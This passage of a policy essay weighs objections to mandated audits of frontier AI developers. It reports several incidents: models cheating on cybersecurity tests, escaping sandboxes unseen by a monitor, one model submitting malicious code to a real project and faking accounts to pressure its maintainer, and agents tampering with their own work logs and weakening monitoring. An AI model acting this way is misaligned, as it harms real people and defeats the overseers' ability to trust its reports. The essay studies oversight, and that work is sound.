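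Cheating can make a model look too capable, just as suspicion that it is being tested can make it look too safe. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules of AISI's cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. When asked afterwards, the models said this was wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read the test records to keep cheating from inflating the published results, but this takes time. Cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another independent tester.

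AISI also measured how often a model could break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, without alerting a monitor that watched only its actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. An auditor could honestly report either 45% or 16%, and a company would probably prefer 16%.

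In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Developers have a reason to want a new test when their models saturate the old one, but little reason to complain about a test that their models pass because they recognise it. Recognition is therefore more likely than saturation to remain a problem, for the same reason that carmakers were content with Europe's unrealistic driving test.

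### Tests that reached real people

Testers have also had to change what they test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot, prompting it as a user would. Developers now sell agents, so testers give models tools and sometimes internet access to find out what they can do. In 2026, tests of this kind went wrong at several organisations.

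In UK AISI's July test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). AISI found that no harm resulted.

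Other cases began with a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic disclosed four between July and September in which its models broke into real systems. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In a separate AISI test, an error made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

The models' explanations don't settle what these tests measured. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the July test and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's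 reasoning mentions a simulation.

UK AISI changed its testing methods in about eight weeks, less than the three months that the earlier estimate allowed an auditor for such a change. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI published its incident report on August 4, paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, and had resumed most of its work by October 1. During that time it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. AISI could move this fast because no law prescribed its set-up. If a statute had required tests with open internet access, a developer that copied AISI's precautions might have broken the law.

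On October 12, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated the problem more generally, saying that progress in AI had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because some risks now arise while a model is still in development. AISI added that it was not seeking to mandate requirements, and that the best practice it hoped to establish with developers could later inform formal standards. A public body with three years of experience testing frontier models thus accepts something close to P1.

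### Whether audits of procedures age too

These findings concern tests of models. When an auditor compares a developer's test logs and minutes with its frontier AI framework, the accuracy of her work doesn't depend on what the model is aware of or how high it scores. Most of the audit that Illinois requires is this kind of comparison, so P1 is much weaker for that audit than for a test of dangerous abilities. But procedures can go out of date in other ways.

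| Change | Effect on a test of the model | Effect on an audit of procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reach the maximum | The test no longer separates models | The auditor can still confirm that the company ran the test |
| The model suspects a test | The result may look too safe | The auditor may correctly confirm a release decision based on a misleading result |
| Risks arise during development | A test just before release comes too late | The auditor misses them if the framework covers only releases |
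| The company rewrites its framework | None, if the same test continues | The auditor has to apply a different standard |
| AI agents can alter company records | Testers have to protect their own logs | The auditor can rely less on the company's logs |

Developers' safety frameworks have changed a good deal. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. A company that promises less can get a better audit report without changing anything else. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who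 makes decisions. This fits P4, since the companies wrote more as the deadlines approached but did not always commit to more.

The reliability of records is a newer problem. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to tamper with their own work logs and weaken the monitoring of internal tasks, according to 凤凰网科技. The agents' reasoning remained readable in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in tampering with it. Still, just as financial auditors have long had to ask whether an employee could have changed the books, an auditor of an AI company may have to ask whether its software could have changed a test log before relying on it.

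Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving her none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. Interviews, an old audit technique, won't become obsolete as models improve, but auditors who spend months among a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them.

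The difference in ageing weakens one part of the objection and strengthens another. Saturated benchmarks are not evidence that an auditor can't check whether a company kept its promises. But if an auditor accurately confirms every year that the company ran a test that stopped working in the first year, the audit will become the kind of reassurance described in P4.

### What developers did about 179 serious findings

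Good tests reduce risk only if somebody acts on them. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on November 18, 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies and governments had done so. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and sorted the findings in stages:

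| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to judge whether something might be a hazard. They counted a company as having responded to a finding only if it took a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Companies did this for 25 of the 179 findings. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

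None of this happened under an audit mandate, and evaluations were largely voluntary at the time. If the companies did ignore many of these findings, they wrote frameworks that treat certain hazards as serious and then did little about hazards of that kind, which is decoupling. Mandates may make decoupling worse, but delaying them would not prevent it.

Casper and colleagues also compared the organisations that evaluate AI with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal arrangements inspired by those industries could make companies' responses more consistent. Evaluators would have secure access to models, companies would have to respond to findings and fix problems, and someone would verify the fixes and follow up later. Similarly, plants in the Gujarat experiment cut their pollution when accurate reports reached a regulator that could close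 them. But the paper compares institutions and doesn't measure how often food or drug companies respond to inspectors, so there is no equivalent figure from other industries to compare with the 86%.

### What a missing response can mean

A company may have acted on a finding without saying so. It has good reason to keep quiet about a repaired security flaw, because a detailed announcement could help attackers find similar ones. It might also fix a problem in its next model without mentioning who discovered it. AISI works with developers to strengthen their safeguards, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. A study that counts only explicitly attributed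 fixes could miss much of the work behind that improvement.

If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, 43% of the 179 would still have had no proper response. To bring the share below 10%, companies would have had to deal privately with at least 137. They may have done so, but outsiders can't confirm it.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, also relied on public documents. It warns that this method probably underestimates what companies do, but that a company can also acknowledge a risk without doing anything effective about it, so public statements can mislead in both directions. OpenAI, for instance, built a new test after one of its agents was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised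 target in 48% of cases and the new one in none. This is a specific public response to an incident, but OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a model that recognised the test might have scored just as well.

Some findings may also have been wrong or no longer important. If P1 is true, a few of the 179 probably came from faulty tests, and a company that ignored those made no mistake. Others may have concerned models that the developer had already replaced. The latest reports came out in August 2026, which left companies little time to respond before the study appeared. None of these explanations seems likely to account for most of the 154, but no one has published the figures needed to check.

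The sample leaves out whatever evaluators never published. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that some contracts could let a developer withdraw from an assessment and block the release of adverse findings. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about new models. The developers did 68% of these themselves and helped fund some of the outside evaluations. Testers who depend on a developer's money have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had.

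Finally, these were evaluations, in which an evaluator reports what a model did. No company had to pass or to obtain an opinion on its compliance, so the study can't show whether companies and auditors would work towards a clean report, as predicted in P4. It is better evidence about the alternative to a mandate, which is preferable according to P5.

### Testing and response without a mandate

Voluntary testing has produced better methods. Epoch replaced its benchmark within weeks, AISI rebuilt its testing environment in about two months, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a report it could publish without their approval. These examples count against NTIA's argument that methods need a mandate to mature, at least where well-funded researchers are willing to do the work.

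Developers still give AISI access to their models voluntarily, however. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release but has no legal power to make a company share a model. They write that its arrangement with developers has come under threat. AISI itself isn't asking for mandatory requirements, but the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a different view in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British policy.

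There is little sign that tests are starting to last longer, which would be a reason to postpone a mandate. The new mathematics benchmark may last longer than the old one because it uses problems that no human had solved, but AISI found that the conditions for monitoring models deteriorated between May and December. Tests may keep going out of date for as long as models improve at this speed. If so, a legislature that waits for mature methods could be waiting until progress slows, while developers release many more models.

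A law can deal with unanswered findings without prescribing a test. It could require a developer to reply publicly to any serious finding within a fixed time, say what it has changed, and let someone check the repair. This duty would not freeze a method, because it would apply equally to findings from newer tests. The Illinois law contains no such duty, but an auditor there could ask why a developer did nothing about a hazard when its own framework promised action. The auditor could ask this even if the tests were immature, provided the framework was specific enough and someone had told the auditor about the finding.

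## Measurements that could confirm or refute the objection

The first Illinois audit reports can help settle this dispute only if supporters and opponents of the mandate commit to predictions before the reports come out. Otherwise, each side can claim any result as proof. Supporters could cite clean reports as evidence that developers are complying, while opponents could call the audits box-ticking. A long list of violations could be taken to show that auditors are doing their job or that the criteria are arbitrary.

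### Predictions that could fail

| Premise | What to measure | What the objection predicts | What a defender of mandates predicts | When data could exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | How many of each year's audit procedures date from the first round | Nearly all, even where better ones exist | Auditors drop procedures as better ones appear | 2029 |
| P3 | Time from a test's known failure to its removal from audits | Two or more further rounds of audits | Gone by the next round | 2029 for short delays, 2031 or later for long ones |
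| P4 | Share of serious findings that lead to a documented change in practice | No higher than the 14% that the Belfer Center's study found for voluntary evaluations | Well above 14% | 2029 |
| P4 | Share of deliberately planted defects that auditors find | High for missing documents, low for bad practice and useless tests | High for all of them | 2027, if somebody pays for a trial |
| P4 | Whether a second auditor with the same access agrees (re-performance) | The second auditor finds violations that the first left out | The two mostly agree | 2028, if somebody arranges it |
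| P4 | Compliance during the audit and in the rest of the year | It falls when the auditor leaves | It stays about the same | 2028 |
| P5 | How fast auditors get better at finding planted defects | As fast before the mandate as after it | Faster once companies have to buy audits | 2027 to 2030 |
| P5 | Safety practices inside and outside the audit's scope, before and after 2028 | No gain, or gains only on audited items | Gains on both | 2030 |

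The cut-offs are a matter of judgement. An objector could reasonably choose different ones, as long as she does so in advance.

Counting changes in practice requires a strict definition of change. Suppose a framework promises monthly security tests and the auditor finds that the company tests quarterly. The company can start testing monthly or amend the framework to promise quarterly tests. Either step removes the deviation from next year's report, but only monthly testing improves safety. As Levi and colleagues explain, the Illinois auditor must describe each deviation and recommend improvements, so researchers could trace what happened to each unredacted deviation. The developer must also keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, which would help later investigators.

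### What 18 clean reports would mean

If the law covers six developers, annual audits will produce 18 reports in three years. If each audit had a 15% chance of finding a serious violation, all 18 reports would be clean about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05). So 18 clean reports would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates of serious findings above about 15%.

Even this is optimistic, because it treats the reports as independent. A developer that passes in 2028 will probably pass in 2029 for the same reasons. If each developer's three reports always agreed, there would be only six independent results, and the true failure rate could be as high as 39%.

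The calculation also assumes that auditors report every violation. Ordinary auditors in Gujarat hid about two-thirds of violations. If auditors of AI developers did the same, 18 clean reports would be compatible with serious violations in up to 46% of audits. Auditors who approved everyone without looking would produce the same 18 clean reports as honest auditors of six faultless companies, so a clean record of any length can't distinguish box-ticking from real compliance.

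Reports of serious violations would be more informative, since an auditor who approves everything would never write them. But such an auditor could still report a few minor faults to look independent.

Other records could expose some of the mistakes. According to Cooley, large developers must report safety incidents and, normally every three months, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If an auditor approves a company's incident procedure in March and an incident in June shows that nobody had followed it for a year, she missed something. Employees may notice such problems sooner. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must run an anonymous reporting process and give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of the disclosures, which an auditor could request.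 But incidents and complaints will be rare, and their absence is weak evidence that an audit was sound.

### Planting defects

Researchers can learn what auditors miss by planting defects in a developer's records. They could take a copy of one year's records, remove a committee's approval of one release, backdate its approval of another, delete the worst of five test results, and swap a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks for one that any model would pass. An auditor would then examine the copy with the time and access of a normal audit.

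If auditors found 15 of 20 planted defects, the best estimate of their detection rate would be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 51% to 91%. If they found 75 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 65% to 83%. Twenty defects are also too few to rank audit firms. If one firm found 15 and another found 10, the firms could still be equally good, because two equally good firms would differ by at least that much about one time in five by chance.

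The overall detection rate matters less than the rate for each kind of defect, because P4 predicts that auditors will catch missing documents and overlook useless tests. If the 20 defects were split evenly among four kinds, finding all five of one kind would show only that the detection rate for that kind was probably above 48%. A useful trial would need well over 100 defects. It would also need some untouched records, or an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

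Auditors who know about the trial may work harder than usual. Researchers could avoid this by secretly planting defects in a real audit, but they would have to tell the auditor before she finished her report. Otherwise, the developer would publish a violation that never happened.

Some defects should lie outside the audit's scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential risks or protect companies more than people. If auditors overlooked a dangerous ability because the developer's framework didn't mention it, the fault would lie in the law's scope, and better auditors wouldn't fix it.

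The same trial could show whether a method has become outdated. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, support audits but argue that fixed standards are harmful, because standards produced today will probably be insufficient within a year. Researchers could test this by having one team of auditors use the methods of 2028 and another use those of 2030 to look for the same planted defects. If the old methods found as many defects as the new ones, keeping them would have done no harm, and P3 would be false for those methods.

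### Repeating an audit

Re-performance, in which a second auditor repeats the first one's work, is the equivalent of the back-checks in Gujarat and doesn't require anyone to invent defects. The second auditor should not depend on the developer for future business, or she may be lenient for the same reasons as the first.

High agreement can be misleading even if the auditors don't rely on the same useless test. Suppose each auditor approves 90% of a developer's commitments. If each chose which ones to approve at random, they would still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 85% agreement would be barely better than chance. Researchers should concentrate on the commitments that at least one auditor rejected.

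They should also compare individual commitments instead of whole reports. If the state repeated two audits a year, it would have six pairs of reports after three years. Even if all six pairs agreed on the overall verdict, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 39%. With 30 commitments in each framework, these pairs would give 180 comparisons, although judgements about the same company are partly related.

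The second auditor should probably have the first one's code and raw results as well as the report. In *Auditing the Audit*, a small case study of two models and five benchmarks, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own checks of whether safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They found that software details that don't appear in the reported numbers could produce an audit's conclusions, and none of their own results counted as confirmatory under a six-point quality check. In Illinois, a developer can stop the auditor from copying anything, so even the first auditor might not have the code or raw results.

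### Measuring whether methods freeze

To measure the delay in P3, researchers need to know when a test failed and when auditors stopped relying on it. They could date the failure from the first public statement by the test's maker or a government institute that the test no longer works. This would work well for saturated benchmarks but badly for tests that models recognise, because the measured delay would leave out the time before anyone noticed the failure.

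Early results will also look better than they should. If a test fails in mid-2028 and auditors use it for another three years, nobody can observe the full delay until mid-2031. An average calculated in 2030 would include only the tests that auditors had replaced quickly, unless researchers also counted those still in use. Annual audits add up to a year of uncertainty to each measurement.

P2 predicts that audits will settle on the first round's procedures. To test this, researchers can compare each year's reports in pairs, and six reports make 15 pairs. But if two firms each audit three developers, both reports in six of those pairs will come from the same firm and look alike anyway, which leaves nine useful pairs. Researchers should compare the procedures auditors carried out rather than the wording of their reports, because the law prescribes much of what a report contains.

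Confirming P2 would require evidence that auditors kept the first round's procedures after someone had published better ones. Growing similarity among audits would not confirm it alone, since auditors might all be switching to a better method. Redacted reports may not show which is happening.

### Why comparing states is weak

Illinois requires audits of large frontier developers, while California and New York don't. Comparing safety across these states would reveal little about whether audits work, because developers operate nationally. If an Illinois auditor persuades a company to protect its unreleased models better against theft, people in all three states benefit equally. The difference in safety between the states would be close to zero whether the audits worked perfectly or did nothing. DLA Piper (2026) expects the state laws to become a de facto national standard for transparency,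 which would make the states even harder to tell apart.

Comparing developers before and after 2028 is somewhat better, because two years of Californian frameworks will predate the Illinois audits. However, the companies in the White House accord are due to have auditors a year before the mandate, and their models will have changed a great deal by 2030. An improvement after 2028 could therefore have several causes.

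Researchers could also compare a company's performance on its audited duties with its performance on duties outside the Illinois audit, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. If the company improved only on the audited duties, that would suggest the audit had an effect, and if it got worse at everything else, that would fit Power's idea of colonisation. The audit duty starts 90 days after a developer first qualifies, so a company that reached the law's thresholds in 2030 would provide a before-and-after comparison at a different date from the others.

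Six companies are too few for a useful randomised trial, but a state could randomise their commitments instead. If six frameworks contained 30 commitments each, officials could pick half of the 180 at random for an unannounced second check, then compare compliance between the two halves the next year. With 90 commitments in each group, they would probably detect a difference between 95% and 80% compliance. Like the experiment in Gujarat, this would not test P5.

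### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) supports audits but warns that they could become "a checkbox exercise". It gives two reasons. The first, which closely matches P4, is that companies tend to optimise for any measure that becomes a target (Goodhart's law). The second, which closely matches P3, is that traditional standards take years to update while AI changes within months.

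They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an audit could have found:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor should catch | What she could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas she samples; cherry-picked test results | Problems elsewhere; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
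| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and his colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought the two highest levels might become possible in 2027, but only with significant investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

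The levels would make false reassurance less likely, since a reader would know that an AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word, but companies could still buy the cheapest audit. An AAL-1 auditor would probably also miss obvious decoupling, such as committee minutes that staff sign after a release. The lists of what each level should catch are predictions, which could be tested by planting defects for auditors to find. If AAL-2 auditors regularly missed cherry-picked results, the list for that level would overstate what its audits catch.

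Brundage and colleagues also want funders to pay for public measurements of audit quality, including whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could repeat audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. This body could produce much of the evidence on P4. It would protect less reliably against P3, because the PCAOB left temporary standards in force for more than 20 years.

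Their idea of letting conclusions expire deals with P3 more directly. Each audit would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and its conclusion would lapse or need review when those conditions changed. They also write that "standardization should not lock in immature practices" and want auditors free to choose their methods. To limit abuse of that freedom, they suggest auditors register their questions, metrics and pass marks before seeing results. If these registrations became public, even after a delay, researchers could see which methods auditors were using each year without relying on redacted reports.

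Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and might gain from more audits. This is a reason to have somebody else measure audit quality.

### Checking promises and publishing evidence

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, discuss voluntary reviews much like the audits that Illinois will require. They point out that a review becomes box-ticking when the company's commitments are so vague that almost any behaviour satisfies them. For example, Anthropic's framework at the time said that the company "may also solicit external expert input", which it could hardly fail to comply with. They suggest that companies state what would trigger a consultation and that reviewers list commitments too vague to check. The share of such commitments would be easy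 to publish every year. If it stayed high after several audits, that would support P4.

Homewood and colleagues also suggest translating each promise into specific controls and testing a random sample of them. For instance, a company that promises to keep a safety assessment accurate after release might assign two people to monitor it and review the threats every three months. Random sampling lets outsiders estimate how often controls fail. If an auditor tested 40 controls and two had failed, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 17%. But the same approach could encourage colonisation, and Homewood and colleagues warn that rigid controls could make it harder to respond to new risks.

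They also expect some "review-time behavior", meaning that staff follow the rules more carefully when a review is due. An auditor could measure this by comparing logs from the audit weeks with logs from randomly chosen weeks earlier in the year. Scheduling reviews before major releases would put the extra care where it is most useful, but it might delay those releases.

The proposals on publicity vary in how much evidence they would produce. In the minimal version, a company announces that a review took place, which gives outsiders almost no evidence about P4. In the most comprehensive version, the public sees a summary, while governments and other selected parties receive the details. Another option is to publish a detailed report with planned follow-up actions, which would let anyone check a year later whether the company had taken them. A company could also delay certain releases until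 it complies in key areas, which would give it a strong reason to act, but also a reason to choose a quick, inadequate fix.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, considers what to do before such evidence exists. It uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between entrenching ineffective policies and waiting too long. It presents California's SB 53 as a way to reduce the dilemma, because companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. The report supports this approach but expects the first choices about it, such as how detailed frameworks should be, to shape how California manages risk for years. Supporters of regulation therefore share part of the worry behind P3.

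California's approach is already producing frameworks and incident reports that will be useful as a baseline. They can't test P4 on their own, because companies write most of the material and can publish an excellent description of a decoupled procedure. The Carnegie report acknowledges that California needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment, as well as enough information about serious incidents.

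Re-performance and planted defects would provide the most direct evidence on P4, and both could begin without a new oversight body. Repeating two of six audits would cost at least $2 million a year at the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit. Illinois may charge large developers fees to cover administering its Act, but it is unclear whether those fees could pay for repeated audits. The state also has no explicit right to the unredacted material that a second auditor would need, so it would probably have to amend the law or get the developers' consent.

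A trial with planted defects could start sooner. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. A developer that did this in 2027 could let researchers hide defects in a copy of its records for the auditors to find. Without such trials, nobody will know how good auditors were before the mandate, so it will be much harder to tell whether the mandate made them better or worse.
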